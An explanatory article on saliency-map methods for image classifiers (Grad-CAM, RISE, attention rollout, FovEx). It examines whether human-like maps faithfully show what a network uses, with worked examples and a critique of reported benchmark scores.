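# Human-inspired saliency explanations for image classifiers, and whether they show what the model uses

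## What saliency maps show, and what "human-like" and "faithful" mean

A saliency map is a grid of scores laid over a picture, meant to show how much each region contributed to an image model's output. It is usually drawn as a heat map, with red for high scores, and is sometimes called an attribution map. Researchers use these maps to find out why a classifier, a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, gave a particular answer. Some methods for making the maps borrow from human vision. They simulate eye movements, learn from recordings of where people looked, or train the network until its maps resemble human ones. The resulting maps tend to look sensible to people, but that does not establish that they describe what the network did.

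The success of convolutional networks created the need for saliency maps. These networks date from around 1990, and in 2012 one of them achieved an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus recount this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) and complain that nobody had much idea how such networks did so well, which left trial and error as the way to improve them. One of their remedies was to cover part of a photograph, run the classifier again and see how the score changed. If the score fell sharply, the covered part mattered. Several of the methods below are quicker or finer versions of that experiment.

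### From picture to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the model as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters, which are blocks of learned weights, across this grid. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the picture matches the filter's pattern. A rule called ReLU then sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns, up to parts of objects.

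The network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, studied had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others. After these came fully connected layers, in which every output draws on every input, ending in 1,000 class scores $S_c$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

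Training adjusted the network's weights using 1.2 million photographs labelled only by class, with no indication of which part of each picture should determine the label. A network that recognises dogs by the lawn they stand on scores as well as one that recognises them by their faces, as long as its labels are correct. Researchers call a cue like the lawn a shortcut.

A vision transformer (ViT) starts by cutting the picture into square patches. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 picture gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned linear layer turns each patch into a list of numbers, a token, and the model adds one extra token, the classification token, that corresponds to no part of the picture. The tokens then exchange information through self-attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and the model compares every query with every key:

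$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = A\,V$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of a query, and row $i$ of $A$ holds the weights, which sum to one, that token $i$ uses to combine the values of all the tokens. Each block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. A skip connection adds the block's input to its output, so each token keeps its earlier information. After the last block, the model computes the class scores from the classification token alone.

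### The question a map answers

In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally define an attribution method as one that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns $d$ importance scores. Infinitely many sets of scores would fit, because there is only one prediction but $d$ unknowns, more than 50,000 if each pixel of a 224×224 image is a feature. Researchers therefore impose conditions to narrow the choice. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the prediction, and sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. Wang and colleagues warn that a map can meet such conditions and still be useless.

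Two saliency methods can correctly produce different maps for the same picture, because one may measure what happens when a pixel changes slightly and the other what happens when a whole region disappears. A map also depends on which class it is meant to explain. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a widely used CNN called ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep in the flock, possibly because the training photographs contained few black sheep.

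### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

Simonyan and colleagues begin with an easy case. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would show directly which pixels matter. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

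Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives $w$ in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three entries in $w$, one per channel $k$, and its value in the map is the largest of their magnitudes, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ij,k}|$.

A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. This is a narrower claim than saying the network used the pixel. When a network already detects grass with high confidence, making the grass slightly greener may barely change the score, even though removing the lawn would change the answer. Simonyan and colleagues expected the strong gradients to fall on the object, and they entered boxes drawn from their maps in ImageNet's 2013 object-finding contest, with an error of 46.4%. That is impressive for a network trained only on labels, but the contest is a flawed check on the maps, because a perfectly accurate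 map of a network that relies on the background would fail it.

Gradient maps are often noisy, and Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoids much of the noise by working at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there still have a spatial layout, and they respond to things like object parts. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$, before the softmax, with respect to every cell of each feature map $A^k$. It averages these gradients over the map's $Z$ cells to get one weight per map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

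$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. For VGG-16, another standard CNN, the result is a 14×14 grid, and stretching it to the size of the image produces soft blobs. In networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages directly into the class scores, the weights match the network's own up to a constant, and the sum before the ReLU is an exact breakdown of the score. In other networks, the sum is a linear approximation of everything that follows the layer. Even the exact breakdown is over cells of the last layer, and each cell depends on a wide area of the image, so a high value over a dog's face may partly reflect the grass beside it.

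Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against the covering experiment on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient. Grad-CAM matched the effects of covering regions more closely, but the agreement was still weak.

### Random masks

RISE treats the network as a sealed box. Petsiuk and colleagues draw thousands of random masks, multiply the picture by each one so that some regions go dark, and record the class score every time. The map is the average of the masks, weighted by the scores they produced:

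$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a pixel, $N$ the number of masks and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. Leaving aside the smoothing of the masks, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) offers a plain reading: a pixel's score is the mean prediction over the masks that keep it.

Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask as a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to full size and shift it by a random amount. Switching single pixels on and off instead would create speckle that can disrupt the network's output, and the number of possible masks would be enormous. They used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Using so many masks makes RISE slow, and sampling them leaves some of its maps with a noisy background.

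### Attention maps for vision transformers

A ViT seems to come with its own saliency map, since the classification token's row of $A$ already assigns a weight to every patch. The row from a single layer is a poor guide, though, because by the later layers each token carries a mixture from all over the picture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to its sources. They average the attention matrix over the heads in each layer, add the identity matrix to stand for the skip connection, rescale, and multiply the layers together:

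$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1$$

For a picture, the classification token's row of this product, arranged back into the 14×14 grid and enlarged, is the map.

Abnar and Zuidema built and tested rollout on text. On a small model that predicted whether a verb is singular or plural, they blanked out words one at a time and compared the effect with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The large improvement may therefore be specific to the small model and its very simple task.

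Rollout also gives the same map whichever class one asks about, and it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, dealt with both problems by bringing in the gradient. They start from relevance scores, which a set of rules passes backwards from the chosen class so that the total stays constant from layer to layer. They multiply these by the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, drop the negative products, average over heads, and combine the layers as rollout does. A simpler rule followed in Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, which puts the attention weights themselves in place of the relevance scores:

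$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads, the superscript $+$ removes negative values, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix.

Grad-CAM works poorly on vision transformers (ViTs). The most concrete reason is that only the classification token feeds the classifier, so the gradient for every patch is exactly zero at the model's final output and Grad-CAM has nothing to average. The best workaround Chefer and colleagues found was to apply Grad-CAM to the classification token's row in the last attention layer. *FovEx* (Panda, Vilas and colleagues, 2024) adds that skip connections, unstable gradients and attention between distant patches all hurt the method. A ViT token late in the network may hold information from anywhere in the photograph, whereas a CNN's feature map roughly keeps the photograph's layout.

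Chefer and colleagues tested saliency maps for a ViT by masking pixels from most to least relevant and averaging the network's accuracy along the way. They then repeated the test from least to most relevant. A good map gives a low average in the first run and a high one in the second. Their gradient-weighted 2020 method scored 17.0% and 54.2%. Grad-CAM scored 34.1% and 41.5%, so its ranking barely separated the pixels that mattered to the network's accuracy from those that didn't. Plain rollout came close to the gradient-weighted method, with 20.1% and 53.1%. The gradient-weighted method's bigger advantage over rollout is that its maps differ from class to class.

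More recent work has not settled the matter. In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) object that Grad-CAM on a ViT uses only the last attention layer and that rollout's repeated multiplication makes the scores fade or blur. Their method adds layers instead of multiplying them and skips the noisy early ones. All three methods scored low on a measure of correlation between map and model behaviour. Across five datasets, their method scored between 0.03 and 0.16, while Grad-CAM and rollout stayed below 0.05.

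### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms for judging a saliency map come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) build on earlier usage to separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend would probably be better off with no explanation than with one that sounds right but is wrong about the model.

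They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking. Anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation, so an observer's approval can only measure plausibility. Comparing a map with outlines that people drew around the object has the same limit. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A map that marks the road would be correct but would lose points for missing the car.

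Jacovi and Goldberg also don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and anyone determined to find a counterexample will succeed. They want a graded measure, which could show that a method is faithful enough for a certain model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), also about language models, uses the same two terms and the graded view.

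For images, "human-like" usually has a measurable meaning. An eye tracker records fixations, the points where the eye rests, and researchers combine the fixations of many people and smooth them into a human attention map. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define a saliency map's plausibility as its similarity to a human attention map. They measure its faithfulness by removing or restoring the image regions it marks.

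### Scoring a map by removal

Two of the usual removal scores, deletion and insertion, come from Petsiuk and colleagues. Deletion replaces the picture's pixels with a constant value, starting with the most important according to the map, and records the probability of the class at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. Average drop, which Panda and colleagues also use, compares the model's confidence on the full picture with its confidence when only the highlighted regions remain, and a smaller drop is better. A weakness of all three scores is that a partly erased picture is unlike anything the network saw in training.

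These scores can disagree with human judgement. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 1.0, of which 0.6 comes from the grass, 0.3 from the dog's face, 0.1 from its body and nothing from the sky. One map ranks the regions by what the network uses, with the grass first, and another ranks them as a person probably would, with the face first.

| Order of deletion | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Mean |
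|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, face, body, sky | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Face, body, grass, sky | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

The mean stands in for the area under the curve, and lower is better on deletion, so the human-like map is less faithful. Insertion, where higher is better, gives the same ranking, with means of 0.70 for the grass-first map and 0.54 for the face-first map. Average drop does too, since keeping only the grass and face lowers the score by 10%, while keeping only the face and body lowers it by 60%. RISE, keeping each region half the time, would give 0.8 to the grass, 0.65 to the face, 0.55 to the body and 0.5 to the sky. The order is right, but the sky's 0.5 comes from other regions that happened to be visible with it, so the values mean little beyond the ranking.

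If the network changed so that 0.6 came from the face, 0.3 from the body and 0.1 from the grass, the human order would be the faithful one and would score 0.30. A human-like map is accurate to the extent that the network happens to rely on what people rely on, which is what we wanted to learn from the map.

The example simplifies by assuming that the regions contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg find that most heat maps rely on this assumption, which they do not endorse. In a real network, the grass might affect the prediction only when something furry stands on it, and then there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

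Saliency maps that look wrong to a person can reveal a fault in the model, as Selvaraju and colleagues found. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on their test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the search results turned out to show men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy was 90% on a more balanced test set. A method that shifted the maps towards coats and instruments, where a person might look, could have hidden the fault.

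### Where human vision can enter

Human vision can inform how a method perturbs the image, how it builds the saliency map, or how the network is trained. FovEx, by Panda and colleagues, keeps the image sharp around one point and blurs the rest, as the eye does, and moves that point to wherever it most helps the network's prediction. HAG-XAI, by Liu and colleagues, learns from recorded human gaze how to combine a network's feature maps and gradients. For image classifiers, this made the maps more plausible but less faithful. The neural harmonizer is a training routine that penalises a network when its gradient map differs from a human one.

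The risk to faithfulness differs between these three approaches. When only the perturbation imitates the eye, the network's output still determines which regions score highly, though the blur limits what the method can discover. Fitting the assembly to gaze makes the map more human-like without changing the network, so the map can become less accurate about what the network uses. Training changes the network. It may come to use more human-like evidence, in which case a more human-like map can be accurate, or it may learn to produce the right gradients while still relying on the grass.

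## Maps built from simulated eye movements

The human eye sees fine detail only in the fovea, a small central area of the retina, so people take in a scene by pointing the fovea at one place after another. This sequence of fixations is called a scanpath. A researcher can impose the same restriction on an image classifier by blurring a picture everywhere except around one point. If the classifier does better when a certain region is sharp, the detail in that region helped it. FovEx uses this idea to build a saliency map. Most of its method comes from NeVA, an earlier algorithm designed to imitate human eye movements, not to explain networks.

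### Eye movements driven by a network's loss

Schwinn, Precup and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Machine's Gaze*, wanted to know whether a network with foveated vision would explore pictures the way people do, without ever learning from eye-tracking data. NeVA, short for Neural Visual Attention, starts from a task model that someone has already trained, either to classify pictures or to reconstruct them. In front of it sits a layer that blurs the picture $S$ into a coarse copy $\tilde S$ and restores the detail around the current fixation $\xi_t$:

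$$\pi(S,\xi_t) = G_{\sigma_\xi}(t)\cdot S + \big(1-G_{\sigma_\xi}(t)\big)\cdot \tilde S$$

$G_{\sigma_\xi}(t)$ is a grid of weights with a bell-shaped peak at $\xi_t$. The peak's width corresponds to the human fovea, about two degrees of visual angle. A second network, the attention model, receives the partly sharpened picture and outputs the next fixation. Training adjusts this network so that its fixations reduce the task model's loss, which measures the error in the task model's output. As a simple memory, NeVA reduces the sharpness left over from earlier fixations by 30% at each step, adds the new sharp window, and clips the weights to the range from 0 to 1.

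Schwinn and colleagues compared the scanpaths with recordings of people freely viewing three sets of photographs. One measure divides each picture into lettered squares, turns each scanpath into a string of letters, and counts the edits needed to turn one string into another. On MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs, NeVA with a classifier as its task model had an average distance of 4.30 from human scanpaths of ten fixations. The distance was 4.48 for the best of the older models, 5.09 for random fixations, and 3.74 between one person and another. Across four measures on each of the three datasets, the classifier-guided version came first in 11 of 12 comparisons. The older models, which respond to eye-catching visual features, often did better on the first few fixations.

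The side experiments are more useful for explaining a network than this main result. In one of them, Schwinn and colleagues removed the attention model and chose each fixation by trying many positions and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The scanpaths became less human-like. They were also less human-like with an ImageNet classifier than with one trained on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in only ten classes. The scanpath stayed on a single person in a hat in a photograph that the ImageNet classifier labelled "baseball player", and clustered on a woman's arm and the object in her hand in one it labelled "dumbbell". Schwinn and colleagues suggest that a classifier with 1,000 classes, many of them similar, learns to rely on small distinctive details. If so, the narrow scanpath describes the classifier more accurately than the human-like one.

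When the task model was a classifier, the loss dropped sharply at the first fixation of a scanpath and then stayed nearly flat, so the later fixations added little that was needed for classification.

Another experiment flipped the classifier's label by changing the pixels too slightly for people to see. The directly chosen fixations moved, which is encouraging, since an explanation of a label should depend on the label. They also became less useful to a different classifier. When Schwinn and colleagues gave it ImageNet pictures sharpened along these scanpaths, its accuracy was 56.1% with the original fixations and 50.9% with the altered ones. However, fixations scattered at random around the centre of the picture gave 55.7%, so choosing them by the loss barely helped. The benefit might be larger for the classifier that guided the fixations, which is the one an explanation is about.

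### How FovEx finds its fixations

FovEx, published by Panda and colleagues in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025, searches for fixations directly with the classifier it explains, without changing that classifier or using an attention model. In this respect it resembles the less human-like version of NeVA.

The method first makes a blurred copy of the picture $x$ by convolving it with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings:

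$$\bar x = x * \mathcal{G}(0,\sigma_b^2)$$

The default is $\sigma_b = 10$ with a kernel 41 pixels wide. Fur, lettering and sharp edges disappear, while colours and large shapes remain. FovEx then defines a window of sharpness around a fixation $f$. Writing $p$ for a pixel's position, the window is

$$g_f(p) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert p-f\rVert^2}{2\sigma_f^2}\right)$$

with a default width of $\sigma_f = 0.15$. The weight is 1 at the fixation itself and falls off smoothly in all directions. With a single fixation, the classifier would receive $g_f \cdot x + (1-g_f)\cdot\bar x$, the same mixture as in NeVA.

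From the second fixation onwards, the picture also keeps traces of the earlier windows:

$$s_t = G_t\cdot x + (1-G_t)\cdot \bar x, \qquad G_t = \sum_{j=0}^{t}\beta^{\,j}\, g_{f_{t-j}}$$

Panda and colleagues call $\beta$ the forgetting factor, although a higher value means that more is remembered. At the default of 0.1, the previous window keeps a tenth of its sharpness and the one before it a hundredth. FovEx therefore has almost no memory, and each new search comes close to looking for the window that would help the classifier most on its own. The formula also lacks NeVA's clipping. This hardly matters at 0.1, where the weights can't exceed about 1.11, but with $\beta = 1$, ten fixations on one spot would give a weight of 10 and greatly exaggerate the detail there. When Panda and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0 to 1, the maps looked worse as it rose, but the scores were mixed.

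To find a fixation, FovEx moves the window downhill on the classifier's loss $\mathcal L$ for the class $y$ under explanation:

$$f \leftarrow f - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(b(s_t),y\big)}{\partial f}$$

Here $b$ is the classifier and $\lambda = 0.1$ is the step size. By default FovEx takes 20 such steps per fixation and makes ten fixations. The position $f$ affects the loss only by changing which pixels are sharp, so the chain rule shows what moves it:

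$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f} = \sum_p \left[\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial s_t(p)}\cdot\big(x(p)-\bar x(p)\big)\right] g_f(p)\,\frac{p-f}{\sigma_f^2}$$

The bracket estimates how the loss would change if pixel $p$ became sharper. A pixel pulls the window towards itself if sharpening it would lower the loss, and pushes the window away if sharpening it would raise the loss. The first factor in the bracket is an ordinary input gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues drew as a map but FovEx uses only to move the window.

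Pixels have no influence on the search where the picture is already smooth, because $x(p)$ and $\bar x(p)$ are equal there and the bracket is zero. Pixels far from the current window have almost none, because $g_f(p)$ is close to zero, so a search that begins in one corner receives hardly any signal from an object in the opposite one. To help with this, FovEx starts again from a random position when a search stops making progress. In Panda and colleagues' test on a ViT, these restarts spread the fixations out and improved the average drop from 17.6% to 14.0%, but they also reduced the share of the map's total score that fell inside the box around the object, from 51.1% to 47.7%.

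The last step draws the map. FovEx places a Gaussian blob $\varepsilon_i$ at each of the ten fixations, with the same width as the window, adds the blobs up and rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1:

$$E = \mathrm{rescale}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{10}\alpha_i\,\varepsilon_i\right), \qquad \alpha_i = 1$$

Panda and colleagues left the weights $\alpha_i$ all equal. They tried other weightings, which could have made a helpful fixation count for more than a useless one, but saw no improvement on a set of validation images.

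Not counting restarts, ten fixations of 20 steps each require running the classifier forwards and backwards 200 times. RISE, the random-mask method, requires thousands of forward runs. Panda and colleagues report that FovEx is about ten times faster than the other perturbation methods they tried, though slower than methods such as Grad-CAM that need only a gradient.

### Two fixations on one picture

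In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a dog standing on grass, with its face at (0.35, 0.40) and its hindquarters at (0.60, 0.40). Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across and down the picture, and the example treats the window width of 0.15 as a fraction of the picture's side. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.30 on the fully blurred copy. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, it starts at 1.20.

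The first search happens to start on the grass at (0.25, 0.60). The face has a window weight of 0.33 at that distance, so moving the window slightly towards the face makes the face visibly sharper and lowers the loss. After 20 steps the window is on the face, the probability is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

The second search begins at (0.70, 0.55). The face now has a weight of only 0.14, of which 0.10 is memory, while the nearby hindquarters have a weight of 0.51. The window moves to the hindquarters and settles there, with a probability of 0.60 and a loss of 0.51. This position is worse than the first, but no small step improves it.

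If FovEx stopped here, the map would be the sum of two equal blobs:

| Place | Blob from fixation 1 | Blob from fixation 2 | Sum | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Hindquarters | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Midway between them | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Grass where search 1 began | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The face and the hindquarters get the same score, although the classifier did much better with the face. The highest score is at a point on the dog's side where neither search ended. This happens whenever two equal blobs are less than two window widths apart, because their overlapping sides add up to more than either peak. The grass gets a quarter of the maximum score only because it is near the face. A person would probably still find the map convincing, since it shows a smooth patch of colour over a dog.

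### Scores on ImageNet

Panda and colleagues tested FovEx mainly on two classifiers, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the CNN ResNet-50, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They compared it with other methods, including Grad-CAM++, class embedding projection and Meaningful Perturbation. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with a separate weight for each position. Class embedding projection measures how much each patch of a ViT contributes to the representation of the class. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small region whose removal lowers the class score.

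| Method | ViT: average drop (%) ↓ | ViT: insertion ↑ | ViT: deletion ↓ | ResNet: average drop (%) ↓ | ResNet: insertion ↑ | ResNet: deletion ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 14.0 | 0.840 | 0.240 | 11.8 | 0.374 | 0.151 |
| RISE | 15.7 | 0.782 | 0.158 | 11.9 | 0.372 | 0.100 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.1 | 0.818 | 0.157 | 21.7 | 0.368 | 0.108 |
| Grad-CAM++ | – | – | – | 19.9 | 0.361 | 0.113 |
| Class embedding projection | 34.9 | 0.817 | 0.155 | – | – | – |
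| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule | 86.2 | 0.806 | 0.172 | – | – | – |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 29.8 | 0.674 | 0.200 | 86.0 | 0.280 | 0.082 |
| randomCAM (baseline) | 80.7 | 0.682 | 0.395 | 61.3 | 0.287 | 0.212 |

On both networks, FovEx has the best average drop and insertion score but the worst deletion score of any real method. Its lead over RISE on ResNet-50 is tiny, at 0.1 percentage points of average drop and 0.002 of insertion, but its lead on the ViT is larger. FovEx also has the best average increase, which is the percentage of pictures for which the classifier becomes more confident when given only the highlighted regions. It scores 30.4% on the ViT, against 22.2% for RISE, and 61.8% on ResNet-50, against 55.5%.

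The results on ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, follow the same pattern. FovEx had the best average drop (59.7%, against 78.2% for the next best method) and the best insertion score, but its deletion score of 0.214 was the worst of four methods, where the best was 0.074. On two further ViTs, FovEx scored best on every measure, including deletion, but it was compared only with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. One of these ViTs was a ViT-B/16 trained differently from the one in the table. FovEx's average drop was 48.2% on this network and 14.0% on the one in the table, so the score evidently depends a great deal on the network as well as the method.

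Panda and colleagues explain FovEx's weak deletion scores by noting that it looks for regions that are enough to keep the prediction when the rest of the image is blurred. Deletion scores are better when a map finds regions the prediction cannot do without. In a photograph of two dogs, either one may be enough for the label "dog". A map of the left dog alone would then do well on insertion and poorly on deletion, because the right dog would still support the label after the left one was removed. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for regions whose removal harms the prediction, has the best deletion score on ResNet-50 and the worst insertion score.

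One of the FovEx ablations, tests that changed one setting at a time, supports this explanation. More optimisation steps per fixation improved most of the scores but not deletion, so searching harder for sufficient regions did not bring FovEx closer to the necessary ones. The same reasoning makes the insertion result less impressive. FovEx chooses its fixations by sharpening parts of a blurred picture, which is nearly what the insertion test does, so it has an advantage on that test whether or not it gives a fuller account of the network.

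The width of the blobs offers another explanation. A broad, smooth blob ranks a lot of background above the outer parts of the object, so the early deletion steps remove pixels that don't matter. Panda and colleagues tried widths from 0.0375 to 0.3. Wider windows improved average drop and average increase, as expected, since both measures favour maps that cover more of the picture. Insertion was best at 0.15. They write that the deletion metric "decreases" as the window widens. A lower deletion score is better, but they present the decrease as a drawback, so they presumably mean that performance got worse. If so, choosing the width is partly a trade-off between average drop and deletion.

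All these ablations used the same ViT and the same images as the main results. Panda and colleagues say they followed the settings suggested in the NeVA work, which they describe as biologically plausible, but a test on fresh images would have been cleaner. Using only images the model classified correctly is a bigger limitation in practice, because people often want an explanation when a classifier has made a mistake.

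The table's last row, RandomCAM, uses the trained network to draw a class activation map, the kind of map that Grad-CAM generalises, for a randomly chosen class. This gives a score for a map of the wrong class, but does not test whether FovEx depends on what the network has learned. A weight randomisation test would check this by running FovEx on a network with scrambled weights and seeing whether its map changed, but the article reports no such test.

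Ten blobs drawn like FovEx's, but placed at random or near the centre, would also have been a useful and simpler control. RandomCAM's maps have a different shape, so they can't separate the benefit of well-chosen fixations from the benefit of large smooth blobs. In the NeVA experiment, central fixations did almost as well as optimised ones, which suggests that the comparison could be close on photographs with the object in the middle.

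Panda and colleagues also tried FovEx on an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects. They compared it with D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors, on 100 pictures. When they altered the pictures according to the map, the detector's boxes overlapped the original ones by 0.83 for FovEx and 0.09 for D-RISE. On the pointing game, which checks whether the map's highest point lies on the object, FovEx scored 0.7 and D-RISE 0.9. FovEx may miss some objects because the map's peak falls between two fixations, as in the dog example.

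### What the blobs can and cannot show

FovEx produces a sum of ten round blobs of equal size, whatever network it explains. If the default width is again taken as a fraction of the picture's side, each blob measures about 79 pixels across at half its height on a 224×224 image, more than a third of the side. A blob can land on a watermark in a corner, but the map would also mark everything around the watermark. A wire fence or a faint texture spread over the whole background would appear as one or more round patches, and the viewer would have to guess what inside them had mattered.

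The map also cannot show evidence against a class. If a cat beside the dog lowers the score for "dog", sharpening the cat raises the loss, so the search avoids it. The cat then gets a map value near zero, the same as an empty patch of sky that has no effect on the score.

With equal weights, the height of the map mostly reflects the number of fixations rather than the size of an effect. If seven of ten searches end on the dog's face and three on its collar, the face will be higher. This may be because the face matters more to the classifier, or because it is larger and more of the random starting points lie near it. Searches can also return to the same place. Older models of human gaze often include a rule against returning to a place they have just left, called inhibition of return, whereas FovEx relies on a faint memory and random restarts. The flat loss curves in the NeVA experiments make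 the equal weights harder to defend, since they suggest that one good fixation may account for most of the improvement. Panda and colleagues did find that their scores improved with more fixations, but more blobs also cover more of the picture.

The most serious limitation of FovEx's search is that it can only credit a region for detail that the blur removes. Suppose the earlier classifier, which recognises dogs mainly by the lawn they stand on, uses the lawn's colour. The blurred copy is just as green as the original, so the classifier already has that evidence before the first fixation. Sharpening the grass adds nothing, while sharpening the dog's face might add a little, so the fixations go to the face. FovEx would then produce a human-like map of a dog for a classifier that relies mostly on grass. This follows from the gradient formula above, where a pixel counts only if its sharp and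 blurred values differ. A stronger blur would help with finely patterned cues, and it improved every score except insertion in the ablations, but it would not remove the lawn's colour.

Some of the arguments for FovEx concern how plausible its maps look to people, rather than whether they show what the model uses. Panda and colleagues count it in the method's favour that, on ResNet-50, its map covers the whole bird, while RISE and Grad-CAM tend to mark certain parts, such as the head. But the network may well use the head to tell species apart, in which case the smaller map is the better explanation. They also report that FovEx matches human gaze more closely than competing methods do, and they take this as a sign of a more accurate understanding of the model. This follows only if the model relies on the places people look at.

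### Stray spots in transformer maps

Saliency maps for ViTs often contain small bright spots in empty parts of the background. Panda and colleagues cite an explanation from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet and colleagues, 2023). The network repurposes the tokens of some unimportant background patches for its internal computations, which gives those tokens unusually large values. The spots appear in maps from Grad-CAM, class embedding projection and Chefer and colleagues' 2021 rule. FovEx's maps have none, and Panda and colleagues consider the problem solved.

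That is partly justified. An attention-based map shows which tokens the network drew on, and a token that stores other information can be important even if the pixels in its patch are not. FovEx alters the image and tracks the effect on the output, so it should place a fixation on such a patch only if the patch's visible detail helps the prediction. RISE also alters the image, and its maps are equally free of spots.

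FovEx cannot draw a small spot. Its narrowest possible mark is a blob that covers a good part of the picture, so its maps would look clean even if some fixations had landed on meaningless background. Plotting the fixations as points and counting how many fall on the patches with large values would show whether this happens. A second test would be to blur only those patches and see whether the prediction changes. If it didn't, it would be right to leave them out of a map of the picture. But spots at those patches would still be accurate information about how the network works inside, and a map without them would omit that information for anyone who wanted to understand the network's computation as well as its use of the pixels.

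### Foveation inside the network

FovEx also assumes that an ordinary classifier responds sensibly to a mostly blurred picture. Schwinn and colleagues found that their own classifiers' accuracy rose with each fixation but approached its normal level only slowly, which they attributed to the classifiers never having trained on partly blurred pictures. A fixation might therefore score well because it makes the picture more like those the network was trained on, whatever the region contains.

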